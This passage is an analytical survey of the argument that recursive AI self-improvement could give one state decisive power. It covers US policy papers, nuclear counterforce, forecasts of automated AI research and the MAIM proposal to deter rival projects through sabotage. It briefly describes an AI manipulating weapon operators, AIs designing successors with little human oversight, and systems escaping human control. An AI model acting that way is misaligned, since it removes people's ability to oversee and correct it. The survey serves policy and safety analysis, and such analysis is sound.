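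Some writers think the sceptics underrate what a decade of AI-assisted engineering could do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. According to the AI Frontiers edition of the same article, an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy silos before the missiles inside are launched. The article argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. This definition is much easier to test than Bostrom's "complete world domination". It is also demanding, since an American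 strike on China alone would not meet it while Russia's weapons remained intact.

A date in the mid-2030s leaves time to manufacture the new weapons, but it also gives the other side time to build more submarines, decoys and missiles. A much poorer country might not be able to afford them. The military step is therefore most plausible when the leader stays well ahead for years and its rival cannot keep paying for countermeasures. It is least plausible when two powers are months apart, which is when racing seems most urgent. An attack that requires no manufacturing, such as hacking, would be an exception. Disconnecting the weapons from networks is a good defence against hacking, but not against an AI that could manipulate the people who operate them.

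Fearon argues that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence against it would be possible, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The rational response would be to destroy all such research everywhere rather than race to build AGI first. Aschenbrenner's programme depends on an AI that could defeat every nuclear deterrent and that a government committee could still supervise.

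Neither side has settled the question, partly because few people know both AI and nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about both for Foreign Affairs, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI did undermine deterrence, a state might gain unrivalled power to threaten and coerce.

Governments may also react before anyone knows the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines how beliefs about technical progress affect the risks countries will take in putting AI into their nuclear forces. A government that expects its submarines to become detectable might, for example, let a computer order retaliation. That would make an accidental war more likely even if the submarines stayed hidden.

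### The timetable by late 2026

In August 2024 the national security website Lawfare published *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a detailed attack on Aschenbrenner's timeline. Kannegieter disputed the comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, who would not invent court cases or recommend glue as a pizza ingredient. He argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason about situations missing from their training data. He expected good data to run short, perhaps by 2028, and noted that experts never write down much of what they know. He thought an AI researcher that sometimes made things up and then built on them would be useless.

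Kannegieter's argument about reasoning has held up worst. His main evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI scored 43 percent and people averaged 84. OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent that December, though it used an enormous amount of computing power. Leading models still produced made-up information in late 2026, so he was right that this problem would persist. It did not make them useless for research, because they can run the code they write and check whether it works.

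*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives METR's figures for the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The length was about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that Cotra thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. This growth is close to what Aschenbrenner's trend lines implied, although a 50% success rate is too low for unsupervised work.

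His first stage of automation has also arrived roughly on time. He predicted that in 2026–27 an automated engineer with blind spots would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times, and in October 2026 METR estimated that work at Anthropic had sped up by about 1.9 times. His harder forecast, a model that can replace an AI researcher by the end of 2027, remains open, since people at Anthropic were still closely involved in most of the research in August 2026.

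If anything, Aschenbrenner underestimated spending. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. *Investing in the Singularity*, from the investment newsletter Metatrends, cites an estimate by the research firm CreditSights of $750 billion from the largest cloud companies alone. Aschenbrenner also expected a single training cluster to need 10 gigawatts by about 2028. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that Microsoft has contracted for more than that, but the total covers many sites and uses, so it does not confirm his forecast.

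The forecast about spies is the hardest to check. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported the prediction that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, that is, by June 2026. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the companies already. This is a second-hand account of what cautious people assume, and it doesn't establish that anything was stolen. The small gap between open and closed models shows that ideas were spreading, but published papers and job changes could explain that without spying.

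Kannegieter's warning about policy does not depend on his doubts about the technology. He feared that leaders who believed a decisive battle was three years away could justify almost anything to win it, as American leaders had during the red scares and in Vietnam. The forecasts that have held up so far concern automation and money. They do not test the belief that a lead in AI would let one country disarm another, which is what would make extreme measures seem reasonable.

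Aschenbrenner did not expect the government project until 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 the leading American laboratories were still separate private companies, competing for customers and staff.

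## The argument in US government and policy papers, 2016–2025

Nearly eight years before Aschenbrenner published his essays, the White House considered the intelligence explosion and decided that it should hardly affect policy. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, described the idea in one sentence of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In a footnote, the Council added that it was "far from certain" that intelligence would or even could grow explosively. It said machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

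The Council concluded that distant worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away. It also thought near-to-medium-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present ones, such as security and privacy, while funding long-term research.

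The argument about policies holds only if the forecast is right. A government that expected an intelligence explosion within ten years would have had to decide whether to hide AI research from foreign spies, and ordinary work on privacy and safety would not have helped it decide.

In this part of the report, the Council mentions other countries only to advise the government to "monitor the state of AI in other countries, especially with respect to milestones". Researchers had suggested several milestones, including a robot that does housework as well as a person and a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then easily learn to write poetry in Russian. Language models reached the language milestone well before any robot reached the housework one. The Council also warned that competition might make companies secretive and their progress harder to follow. Anthropic's redactions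 in 2026 later had that effect.

Some of the people who had built the recursion argument took part in the consultation. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) mentions the institute's submission and a government workshop on safety and control that June. MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, where Shulman had worked. The Council's footnotes cite a survey by Bostrom, a review of AI predictions by Armstrong and Sotala, and a paper on forecasting that Hanson co-wrote, but the passage on the intelligence explosion has no citations. The footnotes show that the Council knew these writers' work on forecasting, but not that it got the idea of an explosion from them.

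MIRI called the result "very promising". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a comparison between AI and mobile computing, and thought the evolution of the human brain was a closer analogy. He guessed that officials knew this and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

### Two papers from 2024

By early 2024 the leading AI companies openly expected to build AGI, some by the end of the decade. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan for the State Department, warned of "weapons of mass destruction-like" risks from AI. According to TIME, the department commissioned it in 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, under a $250,000 contract. Its first page has a disclaimer that the views are not those of the department or the US government, though people often call it a State Department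 report.

Harris and colleagues worried most about competition between American companies, which they thought were neglecting safety and security to keep up with one another. They warned that foreign governments might steal the resulting systems and use them against the United States, and that countries might start an "AGI arms race" that could end in war. This is step 5 of the recursion argument, but the executive summary presents it without the earlier steps and does not mention AI that does AI research. Its recommendations would slow development through a licensing agency, controls on chips and eventually an international treaty.

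AI research still matters to the plan because the plan relies on what Harris and colleagues call a breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a system equal to the current best from scratch. In their example, a set of rules ensures that training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take at least 18 months. If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, the same computers could do the job in six months a year later, and in two months the year after that. If automated research ran ten times as fast, the drop from 18 months to six would take about five weeks instead of a year. To compensate, regulators would have to lower the limits on computing power every few weeks.

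Mowshowitz notes in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that the report's ideas resemble those of LessWrong, the forum where much of the earlier debate took place, but that the effective altruism movement did not fund Gladstone and had no links to it. The executive summary's references support him. Most are to statements by AI companies and their staff, and none is to Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the documented influence on the report came from the industry.

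In October 2024, the government itself mentioned AI that builds AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The testers were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

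The last three words narrow the White House's question from whether AI could speed up AI research in general to whether a dangerous model could make more dangerous models. The White House listed this ability as a hazard, not as a prize for the country that had it first, so the clause contains step 1 of the argument but not step 2.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House described America's lead as easy to lose. It said the United States had "benefited from a head start", but competitors might soon spend more on research than American companies could match without government help. It also said foreign states would "almost certainly" try to obtain the results of American work. The economic adviser Lael Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called keeping the lead in the most advanced models vital to national security.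 These arguments don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but the memorandum also has a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, so the public text may not include everything officials believed.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote about the memorandum, "This isn't the Manhattan Project" (CNAS 2024). Its reason was that private companies were making most of the decisions about advanced AI and selling it mainly to other companies. Less than a month later, a congressional commission recommended an AI program similar to the Manhattan Project.

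### The Commission's case for a race

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The top one, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, was to fund AGI. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's report that year, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement.

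The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that is only as good as people does not surpass the best of them, so the definition combines AGI with something close to superintelligence. The recursion argument needs a reason to expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, but the Commission's definition merges the two without giving one.

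The Commission based its argument in the chapter's abstract, findings and recommendations only on rivalry between countries. It wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages", will "tip the balance of power in its favor". The closest it came to the idea of self-improving AI was to call AI a potential "force multiplier" that could speed up innovation in other fields, but it said the same of biotechnology, quantum computing and clean energy. The findings list China's spending, military uses of AI and ambitions to lead the world in science, but no Chinese AGI project.

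The commissioners' remarks to journalists followed the same reasoning. Michael Kuiken told Axios, in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He had argued that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he answered that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". This does not answer the question, because it assumes that whoever owns the system controls it. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, an online discussion, quotes from Reuters Jacob Helberg's argument that countries often shift the balance of power by being first to exploit rapid technological change.

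The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's and came five months after his essays, but there is no good evidence that he inspired it. Kuiken did not mention him to Axios, and the chapter draws partly on a February 2024 hearing, held before the essays appeared. A commenter in another online discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, guessed that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essays may have mattered more than the Commission did. That guess is about her father's politics and is not evidence of what anyone in government read.

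### A temporary lead that lasts

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended American restrictions on selling chips to China. Many people thought the restrictions had failed, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

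Amodei was unsure whether this would last. But because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This links step 1 directly to step 3 and makes export controls much more valuable, since a delay of a year or two could affect the balance of power for much longer. His reasoning may still be right, but he had a commercial interest in the policy because it would handicap his company's Chinese competitors.

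Amodei also argued that parity would favour China, which could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. This supports keeping chips from China, but it also implies that factories and organisation matter a great deal, so a lead in software alone might not give the United States military dominance.

The following month Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They warned that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon", change the balance of power more gradually, help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human interests, or cause instability as countries raced to build it. They noted that solving one problem can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get a wonder weapon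 first could provoke instability.

Mitre and Predd were more doubtful than the Commission about the value of being first. They thought that new technology had rarely produced weapons with an immediate, decisive effect, though nuclear weapons were an exception. They also thought that a country's ability to adopt an invention usually mattered more than who discovered it. They still took the danger of a race seriously, because governments might act on a belief in first-mover advantage even if it was false.

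The table sets the six documents against the five steps. A dash means that a step is not part of the document's main argument.

| Document | 1. AI does AI research | 2. Progress speeds up sharply | 3. Gains stay with the leader | 4. Lead becomes dominance | 5. Rivals act beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Mentioned | Doubted | – | – | – |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | – | – | – | – | Stated |
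| White House memorandum, 2024 | As a hazard | – | – | – | Theft only |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | – | – | Assumed | Milder version | Advice to race |
| Amodei, 2025 | Stated | Implied | Possible | Milder version | Advice to restrict chips |
| Mitre and Predd, 2025 | – | – | Possible | Possible | Stated |

In the milder version of step 4, a lead would shift the balance of power but fall well short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes.

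Others in Washington used the prospect of self-improving AI to argue against an AI race. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve themselves. It made the request under the heading of protecting "the presidency from power loss" and warned that self-improving superintelligence posed a "unique risk". The institute was appealing to the president's concern for his own authority, which either a rival's AI or an American one could threaten.

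Later policy papers cite the older literature. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, quotes Good on the intelligence explosion and names Davidson as a more recent source of the idea. Like Chalmers and Aschenbrenner, it ends the quotation before Good's condition that the machine be docile. The think tank IFP has advised the government directly on automated AI research. It recommends better intelligence on foreign AI development and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

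### How long a lead lasts

The Commission expected a leading country to "reap economic benefits far into the 21st century". The battery industry, which its own chapter mentions, gives a reason to doubt this. A Japanese company, Sony, sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but China now has a near monopoly on making advanced batteries.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies this doubt to American AI policy. He thinks the case for dropping safety rules to win the race makes sense only if the winner stays ahead. He argues that AI spreads too fast for that, citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He sees no sense in giving up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts only months.

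People who want the United States to move faster have described the same short lead. Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone plan, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that DeepSeek's models matched American capabilities "from merely months ago at one-tenth of the cost". Amodei put the delay at seven to ten months and thought people had exaggerated the savings. He considered falling costs normal and expected companies to spend what they saved on training better models, so cheaper AI would not make additional chips less valuable.

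The best reply to Abiri is that his figures come from a period when people did nearly all the AI research. They also come from a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, which is a poor test of whether a model can do research. A rapid intelligence explosion could make even a lead of a few months matter. But the government documents do not argue this. The Commission did not use anything like the recursion argument, though it needed one to explain why a lead in AI would last longer than a lead in batteries.

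Even with an explosion, a lead does not become durable automatically. Kokotajlo's correction of 2021 applies here: if everyone's research speeds up equally, a follower who is six months behind stays six months behind. Something has to hold the follower back, and a shortage of chips might do so. Suppose China had a tenth of America's chips and stole its best research model. It could run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so under the formula Kwa used for Anthropic,

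0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1

If a shortage of chips slowed China's research to a tenth of the American speed, China would make about five weeks' worth of American progress in a year. But if it stole the latest American model every six months, its software would never fall a full six months behind. A durable lead in software therefore requires both a shortage of chips in China and good security in the United States. The White House asked for better security in its memorandum, but that request was not evidence that companies could keep Chinese spies out.

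A lead in software may also matter less than US policymakers assumed. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the research staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described how open models let Chinese manufacturers use AI widely without the best chips. Their factories then produce data that American companies don't have, and China can use that data to improve its industrial AI. *Two Loops* warns that even successful controls on computing power for training "may not prevent China from building AI advantages rooted in its physical economy".

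## "Superintelligence Strategy" and the turn to deterrence, 2025

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explained why they expected America's rivals to stop a Manhattan Project for AGI, which the Commission had recommended less than four months earlier. They agreed with advocates of racing that a state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate every other state. But the other states would know this too, so a plan to win the race assumes that nuclear powers will do nothing while a rival prepares to dominate them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected those powers to threaten sabotage instead.

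According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, Hendrycks was the Center's director, Schmidt had been chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

The idea of attacking data centres predated *Superintelligence Strategy*. David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Yudkowsky had called in TIME in 2023 for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. Yudkowsky's threat depended on a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat was already emerging without one, because any state that wanted to survive had a reason to make it.

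### Research as the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike the AI-assisted research that companies already do. In their example, a developer has an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and makes 10,000 copies of it. Even if this workforce, equivalent to a million people, made research only ten times faster, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year. They offered the tenfold figure as an illustration, and it looks as cautious as Aschenbrenner's did.

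*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly takes step 2 of the recursion argument from earlier work instead of arguing for it. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support the step mainly by quoting the heads of AI companies, including Amodei's remark about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. They add that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a good reason for governments to worry about a recursion, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

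A race would also give each side a reason to remove people from the process. If research runs ten times as fast, a project that pauses for a month to check its AI's work gives up ten months of progress at the ordinary pace. A government that fears its rival will be tempted to skip the check, and the AIs will then design their successors with hardly any human oversight.

Hendrycks and colleagues feared that the state running the recursion might keep control of the result and be able to dominate its rivals, or lose control of an AI that might then destroy everyone, including those rivals. A rival is in danger either way, so it doesn't need to know which outcome is more likely before it decides to act. The case for stopping the winner therefore holds even if nobody can control a superintelligence, whereas Aschenbrenner's case for racing requires that the winner can. Hendrycks and Khoja point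 out that even the winner's allies would have reason to object.

The two dangers also explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" seeks to deter the research itself. Nuclear powers have lived with one another's weapons for decades, but a state with far better AI could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja consider that ability more important than any particular weapon. A rival that waited to see a finished weapon might no longer be able to respond. If researchers lost control of an AI, the harm could begin inside the project, without any weapon being built.

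### How the threat would work

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a situation in which no state dares to seek dominance through AI because its rivals would disable the project. Rivals could do anything from covertly interfering with a training run to physically attacking the infrastructure behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are vulnerable to all of this because the leading ones need enormous data centres that are hard to bury, depend on a few suppliers for their chips, and protect their secrets poorly.

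Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the state making threats:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
- China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

He gives the claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so all three together are about 25 percent likely. He notes that the later claims also affect the earlier ones, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The United States and China could swap roles, and Russia might have a stronger motive than China because it has less hope of catching up in AI.

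Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to American work would have let China catch up. That would relieve the fear of American dominance but do much less about the fear of losing control, since both countries could then start a recursion at the same time.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to stabilise this situation as well as predict it. They recommended that governments explain which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to inspect one another's facilities. They also wanted an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe measures that would show a rival how seriously a state objected and give the rival a chance to back down before the state used the worst ones.

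This leads to strange advice about secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to do almost anything to keep Chinese spies out. Delaney observes that someone who prefers MAIM to racing should want the laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without using missiles. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article went further, calling the theft of a model arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides, which on this view could prevent a war.

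The presidents Miller imagined in 2012 had already bombed one Chinese AI project and started a nuclear war over another. They act at the last moment, on reports from spies, while a government following MAIM would announce its limits early and begin with minor disruption. Sabotage might make the warning more credible than it is in Miller's story, where the Chinese premier probably takes the president's phone call for a trick. But a limited attack requires a known target, so a president following MAIM would have no better option against a project as well hidden as the one that drove Miller's president to nuclear war.

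### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The two kinds of deterrence differ considerably:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What states deter | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate through AI |
| When they use force | After the attack | Before the attempt succeeds |
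| What the threat requires | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can see and disrupt |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Until states can verify an agreement |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an obvious red line, visible attacks, a known attacker and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They find that MAIM clearly lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the seven matter only for retaliation. They argue that under MAIM a state disrupts a project because it finds the project threatening, so it does not have to survive a first strike. It does not have to reveal itself either, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

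This answers part of the criticism, but it also makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War by making peace depend on both sides being ready to strike first, rather than on both knowing that a first strike would be futile.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In Mueller's terms it is closer to prevention, because the rival has not yet prepared an attack. Iran is also a poor parallel, since it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet atomic bomb project is a closer one. The United States did not attack it despite having a nuclear monopoly, which counts against the claim that great powers will always act to stop a rival from gaining a weapon they fear. But Soviet bombs would only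 end an American advantage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a rival about to gain permanent dominance.

Writers also disagree over who would be the aggressor. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their answer works only if others can tell that a project is such a bid, and most large data centres also serve ordinary customers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the world currently regards training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

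### Nothing to lose by trying

Even a believable threat might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues reasoned that a state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape attack.

The best reply is that states can limit MAIM's threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A state that avoids those methods can then keep the rest of its AI industry. Suppose that industry is worth 10 to a government, dominance is worth 100, and an attack would leave the government with nothing. It would do better to attempt a recursion if it had more than a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage, so rivals would have to be able to stop more than nine attempts in ten to deter it. If dominance were worth 1,000, they would have to be able to stop more than 99 in 100.

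The more valuable the prize is believed to be, the more reason rivals have to threaten sabotage, but the threat is also less likely to work because the sabotage has to be more reliable. Fear of losing control lowers the reliability needed. If the same government thought that half of all successful recursions would end in an AI it couldn't control, and valued that outcome at nothing, a prize of 100 would be worth only 50 to it on average. Rivals would then need to stop only 80 percent of attempts.

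Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers save copies of their work and can restore an undamaged one after an attack, and they can spread computers over many sites. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage or even air strikes stop AI development in an exercise, though he calls this a limited sample. He argues that if attacks only delay AI projects, a state would have to threaten wider punishment, with a greater risk of war.

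Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money protecting its project that it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions to the other side. They also doubt that a government would race at all costs once it foresaw how its rivals would respond.

### A red line through gradual change

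Hendrycks has described the red line as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. The line is also hard to locate. A developer can hand a little more of its research to AI each month, and a rival may never find one step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this method salami slicing. A company can also move toward recursion without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too.

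Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this objection. AI took over more of the company's research and the pace of progress roughly doubled, but people still directed the work. If the Chinese government had waited for full autonomy before acting, it would have seen American progress speed up sharply without anyone crossing that line. No particular percentage of research done by AI would have been an obvious place to draw an earlier line.

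Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. If a stated red line is unclear, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

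But a recursion might be harder to recognize than a nationwide blackout. The example also supports the other side of the argument, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of threat, from the 2018 American nuclear policy review, as a reason China might be afraid to sabotage an American AI project.

How long a rival would have to react depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Abecassis warns that it could be too fast to detect and answer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. The margin may be smaller than they suggest, because the leader would pull further ahead while its rival was still confirming what was happening. That delay would matter less if the leader still needed years to turn its discoveries into weapons, as Fearon expects, but then the rival would also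 have less reason to attack.

### Looking from outside

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, examines the problem of spying on research. It appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which also published his reply. Arnold accepts that chips, computing power and data centres are worth watching, but thinks they can mislead. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it relied on better algorithms and needed less hardware than they expected. A foreign intelligence service could count every chip in a country and still miss an improvement in algorithms.

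It could also raise a false alarm. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and that Washington mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence. Some hypothetical numbers illustrate how common such mistakes could be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its spies would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but would also report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. If they report a recursion, the chance that it is real is

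(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent

A government that attacked whenever its spies raised the alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. It might still attack, because it could see domination by a rival as worse than an unnecessary war. Each side would know that the other might reason this way, so both would have a motive to strike before they were sure. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

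Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say the danger comes from the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, frightened governments would still spy on and sabotage one another, while knowing less about one another's limits. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. He thinks the state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, and the other side would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

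The argument is not entirely circular. A government can ask for inspections without proof of recursive self-improvement, and both sides might accept them because each fears the other's mistakes. But inspection would then depend on a bargain that the United States and China would have to reach before the deterrent threat became reliable.

### If there is no sudden leap

Mazarr rejects MAIM's assumptions about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects it to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with new discoveries often taking years to become useful products. No single moment would then give one country the chance to dominate, and no rival would have to choose between attacking and submitting. He adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

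The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts part of this. The threat to a state comes from the gap in capability between it and its rival, and if both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. But recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a large gap. The dispute therefore returns to steps 2 and 3, which MAIM does not separately resolve. If AI research speeds up only modestly, or if its gains spread quickly, most of the fear of dominance disappears.

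Some of the case for deterrence would remain if AI progress were slower. Even Christiano granted that a major power that stayed years ahead could become strong enough to defeat its rivals. A single careless project could endanger everyone however fast AI advanced, though slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct it. A government with months or years to argue with its rival would also have less need for sabotage.

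Spreading the work across many laboratories would weaken the threat further, because there would be no single project to disable. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. The RAND critics argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion confined to one project is therefore easier to stop than one spread through a whole economy, though it is also more frightening.

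### Earlier lines or stronger defences

Abecassis and the RAND writers criticise many of the same weaknesses but recommend nearly opposite remedies. Abecassis takes recursive self-improvement seriously and wants to stop AI development well before it begins. He proposes red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than automated research. These red lines would prevent or delay much useful AI, and a government would have to accept that before the danger was visible.

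Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks involving AI. He also recommends concealing, dispersing and protecting AI facilities so that a first strike would be pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose similar resilience to counter the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

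These defences would make sense if nobody could gain such an advantage, but a government that still believed someone could might misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting AI projects against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. If the United States moved its data centres underground to discourage a Chinese attack, a Chinese official who accepted MAIM could take this as evidence that the Americans were preparing a recursion.

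## Company appeals and US–China diplomacy over self-improving AI, 2026

If two countries agreed to slow AI development and could verify each other's compliance, they would have little reason to sabotage each other's data centres or put their own underground. Before 2026, most calls for such an agreement came from outside the companies it would bind. Between June and September 2026, frontier AI companies began calling for one themselves.

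### Three appeals in four months

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Alongside its figures on automated research, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify.

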